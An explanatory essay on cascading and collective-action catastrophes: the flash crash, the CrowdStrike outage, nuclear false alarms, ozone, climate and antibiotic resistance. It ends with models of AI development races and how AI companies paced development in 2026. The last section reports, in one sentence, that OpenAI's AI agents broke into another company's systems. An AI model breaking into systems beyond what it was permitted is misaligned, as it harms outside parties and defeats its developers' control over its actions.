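### When automatic rules react to each other

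The banks took years to become alike, but computer programs that follow different rules can push one another in the same direction within minutes. On 6 May 2010, when American markets were already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company set the program to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* notes that it could instead have sold the contracts in one block or managed the sale by hand.

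Such a rule makes sense if heavy trading means many buyers. That afternoon, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within moments. They absorbed some of the contracts at first, then began selling them. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) describes how the fund's program sold faster in response to the increased volume, while the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth like a "hot potato" without adding much real demand.

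A simple calculation shows when a rule like this becomes unstable. Suppose other traders exchange 1,000 contracts a minute on their own account, and every contract the program sells leads to *m* contracts of trading, including the sale itself. Then

sales next minute = 0.09 × (1,000 + m × sales this minute).

The program's sales settle at about 99 contracts a minute if *m* is 1, and at about 164 if *m* is 5. If *m* is more than about 11, sales grow every minute until the program runs out of contracts, much as arms grow in Richardson's model when the reaction is stronger than the restraint. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the effect of a reasonable-looking rule can depend on how often other people resell, which its user cannot control.

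According to testimony by the SEC, the American stock market regulator, the Dow Jones index fell by 573 points in five minutes and reached a low 9.16 per cent below the previous day's close. The fall was too small to trigger the stock market's own trading halt. According to the official report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote in *The Flash Crash*, over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. Futures prices stopped falling after an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. By 3:08 p.m., about half an hour after the program had started, they were nearly back where they had been.

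Kirilenko and colleagues examined the trades of every account in that market. High-frequency traders as a group never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. While prices were falling, their trading was related to prices in much the same way as on the three previous days, so their programs apparently did not malfunction. In an earlier draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders had not started the crash but had made it worse. Both findings can be true, because a habit of selling as prices fall is more dangerous when few buyers are left.

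Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that the official explanation did not convince everybody in the business, and the data company Nanex argued that the fund's program never submitted orders that would execute immediately. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sham orders that contributed to the crash, though how much they mattered is disputed. The fund's sale was also the largest change in any trader's daily position since the start of 2010. The crash is therefore good evidence that automatic rules can amplify a shock, but not that many tiny orders can create one. It also did no damage on a world scale.

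### One error copied everywhere

A single error can cause widespread harm without combining with other people's errors if millions of machines share it. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

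CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch between two parts of the company's software. One part had a template with 21 fields for comparing data, but the other supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because the tests and the early detection rules accepted anything in the last field, so the software never had to look for the missing value. When a new rule on 19 July required that value, the software tried to read beyond the end of its data. Because it ran in the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed.

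Several safeguards could have caught the mistake. The tool that checked new rules approved this one because it also assumed that there would be 21 values. The software didn't check whether it was reading past the end of a list. CrowdStrike also didn't release such rules to a small group of computers before the rest. Inside the company, the outage resembled one of Perrow's accidents, in which several faults were harmless until they combined, whereas the customers' computers all failed because of the same single error.

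Copying leaves the average number of failures unchanged but makes the worst day far worse. Suppose 8 million computers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing each day. If the crashes are independent, about 8,000 computers will crash every day, usually within 200 of that number. If they all crash for the same reason, then on average none will crash on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 8 million will crash on the other day. A repair service that can handle 10,000 computers a day could easily keep up with the independent crashes but would be overwhelmed by 8 million at once. A release to 1 per cent of the machines would have limited the damage to about 80,000.

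One company's mistake was enough to cause this outage, so it isn't a case of many small errors adding up, although thousands of customers had separately made themselves vulnerable by choosing the same product. It does show that a shared error can affect computers worldwide within hours. The harm was modest compared with how far the error spread. By 29 July about 99 per cent of the affected software was running again, and the update had not damaged the computers themselves.

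### Nuclear false alarms

On 28 October 1962, as the Cuban missile crisis was ending, radar operators in Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. A test tape simulating an attack was running just as a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators mistook the combination for a real missile. The office that normally told them about satellites had been busy with other work because of the crisis. Nearby radars that should have contradicted the report were not working. The alarm ended when nothing exploded at the predicted time.

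The political scientist Scott Sagan recounts this case in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which tests Perrow's theory and the high-reliability view against the history of American nuclear weapons. He concludes that Perrow's theory fits that history better. The crisis had helped to cause both the radar watch on Cuba and the missing notice, so the Moorestown errors were not quite a coincidence.

A crisis also makes a false alarm more believable. In an example with invented numbers, a warning system always detects a real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the probability of an attack on a given day is one in a million, about one alarm in a thousand is real. If tension raises that probability to one in a thousand, about half of alarms are real. Equipment errors and errors of judgement can then share a cause, even if the equipment works no worse than before.

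On 9 November 1979, data simulating a large Soviet attack appeared on live screens at the American air defence headquarters. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip costing less than a dollar made screens show attacks by hundreds and then thousands of missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Both times, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. This check worked because the faults were in the headquarters computers and had not affected the sensors, whereas a second screen fed by the same computer would have shown the same false attack.

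In September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm before ground radar could confirm that it was. He distrusted the new satellite system and thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. His judgement was an independent check of a sort, though a different officer might have passed the warning on. That officer's superiors would still have had to believe it and order a launch.

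No false alarm is known to have caused a nuclear launch. The danger was global because the weapons were ready to fire, but historians disagree about how close any of these alarms came to causing a catastrophe. The record is also biased towards making false alarms look safe, since one that led to a large nuclear war might have left nobody to study it. Independent checks need time as well as separate equipment. A missile launched from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, but one from a submarine near the coast could take ten minutes or less, which leaves little time to check a warning.

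## How far have such processes gone, and could one become a global catastrophe?

No false alarm, market crash or software fault has yet killed people on a global scale, but slower processes have done more harm. The collapse of the Newfoundland cod, the thinning of the ozone layer, antibiotic resistance and climate warming all resulted from the separate acts of many people pursuing other goals, though their outcomes have been very different.

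| | Newfoundland cod | Ozone layer | Antibiotic resistance | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who contributed** | Trawler companies and local fishermen | Buyers of fridges and spray cans, supplied by a small number of chemical companies | Patients, doctors and farmers almost everywhere | Billions of people who use energy, and the companies that supply it |
| **How visible the harm was** | Good trawler catches hid it | Only instruments could detect it | Hospitals see it one patient at a time | Scientists have measured it for decades |
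| **What stopped it** | A fishing ban, after the collapse | A treaty, before the worst damage | Nothing so far | Nothing so far, though emissions now grow slowly |
| **How bad it became** | About 30,000 jobs lost | A yearly hole over Antarctica, now slowly healing | 1.14 million deaths in 2021 | About 1.4°C of warming |

People had fished cod off Newfoundland for centuries before large freezer trawlers, most of them European, arrived in the 1950s. The catch peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles and sent most of the foreign boats away. A single government could then limit the catch, but it set the limits too high. Trawlers still caught plenty because the remaining cod gathered in dense shoals, and government scientists who relied partly on those catches overestimated the stock. Inshore fishermen had complained for years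 that their catches were shrinking. By 1992 the stock had fallen to about 1 per cent of its earlier level, possibly in part because of unusually cold water, and Canada closed the fishery. It lifted the ban only in 2024, with a limit of 18,000 tonnes.

Antibiotic resistance has killed far more people. Each course of antibiotics kills susceptible bacteria and leaves more room for resistant ones, so a prescription may cure one patient while making the drug slightly less effective for everyone else. A 2024 Global Burden of Disease study estimated that resistance caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, meaning that these people would have lived if the usual drugs had worked against their infections. It estimated that 4.71 million deaths involved a resistant infection, including those 1.14 million. The study forecast that resistance would cause 39 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, equal to about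 half a per cent of the present world population.

The same researchers put the narrower figure at 1.06 million in 1990, when the world had about a third fewer people, so the death rate has since fallen. Vaccines, clean water and better care prevented many infections before resistance could matter. Restrictions on antibiotic use can also work. After China banned the antibiotic colistin as a growth promoter in animal feed in 2017, colistin resistance in pigs dropped sharply.

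Climate change involves the most contributors and the longest delays. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects total carbon dioxide emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026, up from 42.8 billion in 2025. Fossil fuels account for 38.2 billion of that, down 0.4 per cent, partly because of the oil shock that followed the conflict with Iran. Total emissions grew by 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7 per cent in the decade before.

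The average temperature for January to September 2026 was about 1.47°C above the 1850–1900 level, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026). NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) puts the long-term average at roughly 1.4°C above that level. The United Nations Environment Programme's latest projections for 2100 are 2.8°C under current policies, 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges and 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). All three projections are far below the 15 or 20 degrees in Bostrom's hypothetical.

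### How governments saved the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described this danger in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production, in 1987.

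Hundreds of millions of people used CFCs, but only a few companies made them, and the American firm DuPont supplied about a quarter of the world's output. Governments could therefore control the chemicals at the factory without regulating people who owned fridges. The producers could also develop substitutes and sell them at a higher price. Once American companies expected limits at home, they had a reason to want the same limits abroad.

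From 1990, the treaty banned members from importing CFCs from non-members, which gave other countries a reason to join. Richer members also set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for the change, which addressed the complaint that the rich had caused most of the damage. Every country eventually joined, and they have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the substances the treaty controls.

Monitoring has helped as well. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

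Simulations suggest the damage could have been much worse. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have gone by 2065. In 2021 Paul Young and colleagues calculated that such growth would also have added about 2.5°C of warming by 2100, partly because CFCs trap heat and partly because plants damaged by ultraviolet light absorb less carbon dioxide. With the 2.8°C now projected, the total would be more than 5°C. The variant in Bostrom's footnote, in which industry uses far more CFCs and their effects arrive late, is therefore more plausible than it sounds.

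Climate negotiators have had a harder task, because CFCs were useful in only a few products, while fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. Substitutes are now spreading quickly, and the Global Carbon Project estimates that solar, wind and electric vehicles meet two-thirds of the growth in energy demand. Trade measures have also begun, and since January 2026 importers of steel, cement and some other goods into the European Union have owed a charge for the carbon emitted in making them. Antibiotic resistance lacks a comparable solution, because companies earn little from a new drug that doctors keep in reserve, and bacteria would soon become resistant to one that everyone used freely.

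### Why many such processes stop short

In the herders' model, overuse stops near the point where adding another animal would lose money. Similarly, in many real fisheries, each fish takes more fuel and time to catch as fish become scarce, and the least efficient boats stop fishing before the last fish is gone. Users who depend on a resource also tend to notice when it declines, and Ostrom found that they sometimes make rules in time to protect it.

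This brake works only if the damage raises the user's own costs. Newfoundland's surviving cod stayed together, so trawlers could still fill their nets and their costs rose too late. A driver's carbon dioxide emissions warm the air but do not make petrol more expensive, and the people who suffer most may never have owned a car. Fuel prices do rise when supplies run short, but the world has far more coal than it could safely burn.

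Early warning can replace the missing price, but it only stops a process if people can agree who should pay for stopping it. Scientists explained the danger to the ozone layer thirteen years before the Montreal Protocol and could then watch the hole from space. The warning about the climate came early too. When governments signed the climate convention in 1992, the air contained about 356 parts per million of carbon dioxide. By 2025 it contained 426.8, according to National Herald's *Earth accumulating heat at accelerating rate* (2026).

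A late response is less effective because it takes decades to work. If emissions fell in a straight line from 43.3 billion tonnes a year to zero over thirty years, people would still emit another 650 billion tonnes. The UN Environment Programme estimates that every 200 billion tonnes adds about 0.1°C, so the world would warm by roughly another 0.3°C. If a threshold lay 0.2°C ahead, warming would pass it even if these cuts began the day scientists located it. The ozone layer also recovers slowly, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover around 2066, almost eighty years after governments signed the treaty to protect it.

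Reversing the damage may be much harder than preventing it. The Mail & Guardian reports that bringing warming back to 1.5°C by 2100 would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, equal to eight years of emissions. Apart from tree planting and similar methods, present efforts remove less carbon dioxide in a year than fossil fuels emit in half an hour. The extra heat already in the oceans will remain for centuries at least.

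A crisis can also weaken the institutions that would respond to it. In 2008, India, Vietnam and other rice exporters restricted sales abroad to protect their own consumers. The world price roughly tripled within months, although the harvest was good. Each government had a sensible reason, but together their restrictions turned a moderate market shortage into a crisis for importers.

The droughts of 1876–78 show how much the government response matters. A very strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that disrupts weather worldwide, helped cause drought in India, China and Brazil. Tens of millions of people died, by some estimates more than 3 per cent of humanity. In British India, officials let grain exports continue and gave too little relief. WMO expects the present El Niño to reach record strength by December 2026, with effects lasting well into 2027. Governments now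 have forecasts, food reserves and faster transport, and the coming harvests will show how much less vulnerable the world has become.

### How the global system creates its own dangers

Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too much attention to hazards, the events that could directly start a catastrophe. The outcome also depends on vulnerability, the features of a system that determine how much harm a hazard does. Amplification occurs when the response to a hazard makes the damage far larger than the original impact. Latent risk lies dormant until conditions change, for example after a collapse.

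Food supply illustrates all four. The hazard is drought in several grain regions in the same year, which emissions make more likely. The world is vulnerable because a few crops, companies and exporting countries provide much of its food. Export bans amplify the shortage. The latent risk is that, if the shortage led to a collapse, farmers who had relied on machines and manufactured fertiliser might no longer know how to farm without them.

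Arnscheidt and colleagues don't claim that every danger begins this way. An asteroid, for example, comes from outside the worldwide system of trade, politics and technology, but fossil fuel use, nuclear arsenals and dependence on complicated supply chains all develop within it. Companies and governments that gain from a practice keep it going, even if it makes the whole system less safe. Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge that a few large actors may do much of this.

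They identify three trends that have made the world more vulnerable to large shocks. Countries have become more closely connected, diversity has declined, and people rely more on technology that no single person understands. They borrow a thought experiment that illustrates the same point as the two diversified banks. If someone ties together 100 ladders leaning against a wall, each is much less likely to fall, but if one falls, they may all fall. Food imports likewise make small famines rarer while spreading the effects of a large shortage.

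Other researchers have named parts of this process. A femtorisk is a danger to a whole system posed by people acting below the level of formal institutions and often beyond effective regulation. Synchronous failure is a crisis in which long-building stresses, simultaneous shocks and cascades combine across several systems. A polycrisis is a set of global crises whose causes have become entangled in ways that significantly worsen humanity's prospects.

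The framework explains how a moderate shock could become a large one, but not how probable that is. Its clearest recent example is small: in March 2021 the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade, but shipping recovered. Connections can also dampen a shock, and two dangers together are not always worse than one. If people cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, a nuclear war might interrupt the spraying and allow rapid warming. But soot from the same war would cool the Earth, and preliminary work by one researcher suggests the two effects might partly cancel.

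### The fragile world hypothesis

Manheim makes a stronger claim in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*. He suggests that if technological development continues indefinitely, the whole system will become more fragile until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. None of the inventions needs to be dangerous by itself. In Bostrom's terms, the accumulation of many useful technologies could devastate civilization even if no one discovered a uniquely destructive one.

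Manheim starts with the way that systems depend on their parts. If a system needs all of its *N* parts, and part *i* has an independent chance *F*ᵢ of failing in a given year, then the chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N).

A system can become less reliable even as its parts improve, if it depends on more of them. Suppose an old-fashioned farm depends on a family, a blacksmith and a team of draft animals. If each fails in 1 per cent of years, the farm fails in about 3 per cent of years. A modern farm might depend on fifty things, from satellites and computer chips to remote servers. Even if each fails only a fifth as often, the farm fails in about 9.5 per cent of years. These numbers are invented, and real farmers can often work around a missing part.

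The argument requires three assumptions. At least one critical system, such as agriculture or transport, must keep becoming more efficient in ways that make it less resilient. Economic growth must not make resources so plentiful that people can easily afford backups for everything. And at least some weaknesses must stay hidden until something fails. Manheim says the hypothesis would be wrong if any of these were false.

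For fragility to end in collapse, he adds three further conditions:

- People cannot return to simpler systems, because the old equipment and skills have gone or newer systems now depend on what replaced them.
- Failures are rare enough for society to build far beyond what it could maintain or replace before a serious one occurs.
- Failures either spread from one system to another or have a common cause.

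Companies that invest moderately in safety will prevent most small failures, which may encourage them to build even more complicated systems before a large failure exposes the weakness.

They are also likely to invest too little in resilience, because it is a public good, like protection against extinction. A company that fails can lose no more than its own value, however much its failure harms everyone else.

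Some of Manheim's evidence is persuasive about risks smaller than a global catastrophe. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers that had tried to diversify their suppliers learned that all their makers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory. But a shortage of some paint colours is far less serious than a collapse. In a study of several industries, 12 to 13 per cent of firms' direct suppliers depended on the same supplier further back in the supply chain. Engineers can design for resilience when they choose to, as they have with computer networks, but such designs mostly protect against the faults that the engineers expected.

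The claim that collapse "approaches certainty" is weaker than it sounds, because even a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year would make collapse nearly certain given enough time. The important questions are whether the yearly risk is rising and how quickly, and Manheim gives no estimate of either.

### Does an existential catastrophe need a decisive event?

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord mostly considers dangers one at a time, asking how likely each is to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He treats such a catastrophe as a single decisive event, for example an engineered pandemic. He calls other troubles, such as a war between great powers, "risk factors" that make such an event more likely. He also argues that one such event is more likely than two or more happening together.

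The last point follows from arithmetic if the events are independent, since two catastrophes with a 1 per cent chance each will both happen in only one case out of 10,000. But either of those events would be a global catastrophe by itself, whereas the aggregate route combines events that would not be. Suppose instead that ten serious but survivable crises each have a 10 per cent chance of occurring within a century, and that any three of them would together cause a collapse. The chance of at least three is about 7 per cent if they are independent, and would usually be higher if they shared causes. The assumption that three would be enough is doubtful.

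*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* (Deogin, 2022) makes a related objection. It is the script of a talk by the researcher Gideon Futerman, who posts as Deogin. He imagines a deadly pandemic that can spread only because of international trade. Governments respond by cutting transport, and the cuts, combined with climate change, cause famines and end civilization. It would be arbitrary to call one of these the direct cause and the rest risk factors. Analysts who look for a single "kill mechanism" may also dismiss a danger because they can't describe its whole path in advance.

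Ord replied that he welcomes both approaches, but prefers to start with a simple model and add detail only to correct a clear fault. He asked supporters of complex models to point to important results. Haydn Belfield, another commenter, answered with research on islands that might survive a global disaster. It found that New Zealand grows plenty of food but moves it by road, and has closed its only oil refinery. A study of each hazard separately might well have missed that weakness.

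John Halstead, who wrote a long report on climate change and existential risk, thinks the complexity argument proves too much. He asks why local droughts and heatwaves, if they could set off a worldwide collapse, did not do so in the 1920s, when people were poorer and far more of them died in weather disasters. If the argument were right, he would also expect many other policy failures, from bad housing rules to underinvestment in vaccines, to threaten civilization in the same way.

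Deogin answers that today's closely connected economy is too young for its survival to prove much. If the chance of a cascade were 5 per cent per century, the chance of getting through fifty years without one would be about 97 per cent. That is fair, but the absence of a collapse can't support his own view either. Falling deaths from disasters are good evidence that societies now cope better with ordinary shocks, but poor evidence about how they would cope with an extraordinary one, because the connections that protect people from small shocks could spread a large one, as with the ladders.

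### Estimates for climate change

Published estimates differ partly because they measure different outcomes. The World Health Organization's 2014 figure covers only malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat. Bressler's total and his per-tonne figure cover only temperature-related deaths. The British Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, working with scientists at the University of Exeter, published a much more pessimistic assessment in January 2025.

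| Estimate | Date | Outcome | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization | 2014 | Extra deaths from four causes, 2030–2050 | 250,000 a year |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from climate change within a century | 0.1% |
| Bressler | 2021 | Extra deaths from temperature by 2100, with 4.1°C of warming | 83 million |
| Deogin | 2022 | Amount climate change adds to existential risk | Under 0.01 to 2 percentage points |
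| Actuaries and University of Exeter | 2025 | Deaths if warming reaches 3°C by 2050 | Over 4 billion |

Only the actuaries' figure exceeds a tenth of humanity, which is about 830 million people. It comes from a table that matches levels of warming to possible consequences, and is a judgement about severity, not the output of a model. It assumes 3°C of warming by 2050, whereas current policies are expected to bring slightly less warming than that by 2100. None of these estimates gives the probability that climate change will kill a tenth of humanity.

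Ord said in 2024 that the risk from climate change had fallen since his book, because very high emissions had become less likely and scientists had narrowed the range of possible warming. But in 2022 Halstead took 2.5°C of warming by 2100 as the likely outcome under business as usual, and the UN's current estimate is slightly higher, at 2.8°C.

Halstead relies heavily on economic models. He estimates that the combined effects on farming, sea level, health and work would lower world output by roughly 1 to 5 per cent, compared with a future without climate change. People would still be richer than today. Some newer estimates are much higher. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig concluded in 2024 that one degree of global warming lowers output by about 12 per cent. At that rate, the rise from 1.4 to 2.8°C would lower output by about a sixth, which is severe but well short of Bostrom's threshold for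 devastation.

Deogin objects that such models work best when conditions stay close to today's. They may miss failures that reinforce one another, such as crop losses that lead to conflict and then to worse crop losses. Halstead replies that he has considered routes from climate change to civil war, migration and war between states, and that none adds much to the danger of a war between great powers.

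The dispute is therefore mainly about indirect deaths. Even in Bressler's hotter scenario, famine, disease and war would have to kill about nine times as many people as temperature does for the total to reach a tenth of humanity. A nuclear war or several failed harvests in a row could kill that many, but it would be hard to call warming the sole cause, and nobody can reliably estimate how often warming would lead to such events.

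### Mass death and extinction

If a tenth of humanity died, about 7.5 billion people would be left. Even if 99 per cent died, 83 million would remain, more than most countries have today. Halstead points out that people already live in average temperatures ranging from about 10°C in Britain to about 25°C in South Asia, and that human ancestors survived a world roughly 4°C warmer than today's. He adds that rapid climate change has not usually raised extinction rates over the past 160 million years. Deogin thinks this evidence is thin, and notes that climate change played a part in all five of the largest mass extinctions.

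Harm from many small acts also tends to slow as it becomes severe. If warming killed many people, or left them without cars and factories, carbon dioxide emissions would fall. The gas already in the air would keep the planet warm for centuries, but the amount would rise much more slowly. Extinction would then require something that kept killing the survivors.

Arnscheidt and colleagues describe one way this might happen. Without industrial farming, the population would fall much further and might split into isolated groups. A group can die out if it becomes too small to cooperate effectively, even if it has enough genetic variety to survive. They accept that complete extinction is a "high bar", but a catastrophe could cause it without making the whole Earth uninhabitable.

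A collapse could also be existential if people survived but never recovered. The Industrial Revolution relied on coal that people could reach with simple tools, and most of the easily accessible fossil fuel is now gone. Survivors would have some advantages over their ancestors, such as being able to take metal from ruined cities instead of mining it. It is unknown whether they could rebuild an industrial society without easily accessible coal.

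## Are AI developers caught in such a race?

The heads of several companies that build the most capable AI systems warn that the technology could slip out of human control, but they keep making it more capable. In July 2026, 1,171 people at such companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone down together.

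### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this worry as a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first and switches on its system, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

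A team scores 1 if its own system works and 1 − *e* if a rival's system works, where *e* measures enmity. Every team scores 0 in a disaster. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all of them choose the same safety, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team might have won anyway, and then the cut only makes a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/*n*. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

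se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity lead to less safety. A larger μ leads to more, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but the risk of being overtaken limits how safe it can be. Suppose it leads the second team by Δ and chooses a safety level of *s*. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ, so it would score *s* − Δ instead of *s*(1 − *e*). That isn't worthwhile if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent for a lead of 0.3 and 40 per cent for a lead of 0.6.

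The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, which means that dropping all precautions is worth as much as the largest possible gap in capability.

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

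The risk is lowest in every row when teams don't know their own capabilities, because a team that doesn't know it is weak has no special reason to take risks. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but not always. If μ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

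These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The model has a single prize, and each team makes a single decision that its rivals cannot answer.

### When rivals can respond

Real companies watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any time while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, the only equilibrium among the kinds compared is pacing, in which a leader eventually pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what the firms expect of each other, as in the stag hunt.

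A "low" risk in this sense can still be alarming. Suppose the yearly risk of disaster is constant, and both firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year if they race and by 5 per cent if they keep pace with safety research. By the model's formulas, racing is then worth more to both firms as long as the risk is below about 5 per cent a year. An agreement between them wouldn't help, because they count only their own lost profits, not the harm to everyone else.

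Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder, since a firm that can hide its progress builds a larger lead before its rival reacts. The earlier result that ignorance is safest differs because Armstrong and colleagues' teams have no chance to react. Companies that release new models every few months are more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, though a leader that sees a rival close behind may still be tempted to cut corners on safety.

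*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the shared danger doesn't restrain either side, because both suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it. The loss therefore cancels out when each side compares its options, and only the fear of coming second remains. The argument is correct if the catastrophe is equally likely whoever wins and however fast they go, but not if going slower makes it less likely.

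*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium. In its model, a country scores 1 for winning safely, 1 − *W* for losing safely and 0 for a catastrophe. Suppose that racing raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 100 per cent but adds a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Racing then scores 0.85 on average and waiting scores 1 − *W*/2, so racing is the better choice only if *W* is above 0.3. Whether a government races therefore depends on how bad it thinks second place would be.

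In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how much a race might speed up AI development. In the model, three companies advance from AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. But Gan took both racing figures from another group's scenario and set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at that speed, so the model cannot show that real companies are racing.

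The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If one company slows to the common pace, the others slow only part of the way. If every company has to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the risk falls only to 54 per cent. If they all published their discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead, so they would slow to the common pace without being forced to. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read what they did publish.

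### Is AI harder to govern than other shared problems?

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) tries to measure coordination failures by rating five conditions: several independent actors, choices that harm others, a gain from the harmful choice whatever the others do, a result that everyone likes less than mutual restraint, and obstacles to enforcement. Ratings run from 10 (low) to 10,000 (extreme), and their geometric mean is the "Tragedy Index". Advanced AI scores 3,981, while climate change, nuclear rivalry and bank runs score 1,000 each.

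Dasdan concludes that AI is harder than climate change by "orders of magnitude", but AI's index of 3,981 is only four times climate change's 1,000. Even that factor depends on the scale. If each step doubled the rating instead of multiplying it by ten, the same judgements would make AI 1.5 times as hard. Dasdan concedes that the choice of ten is "somewhat arbitrary". Dasdan also makes an arithmetic slip, as the ratings for present-day competition between AI companies produce an index of about 1,585, not 1,000.

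A bigger problem is that bank runs don't meet the condition that the harmful choice is better for each actor whatever the others do. Depositors gain by withdrawing early only if they expect others to do so, which makes a bank run more like a stag hunt. Bank runs also score as high as nuclear rivalry on the index, although deposit insurance has prevented most of them. And if Fudenberg and Koh are right, AI companies may not meet the condition either once the danger is great enough. The five conditions make a useful checklist, but the index adds little to them.

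### What the companies did in 2026

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic adopted a policy much like this in February 2026. It dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

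Yet companies did slow down later that year. After its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood that month to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but added that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, according to the Associated Press.

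In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan, in which companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and governments would seek an international agreement. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

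*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators the same access, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan.

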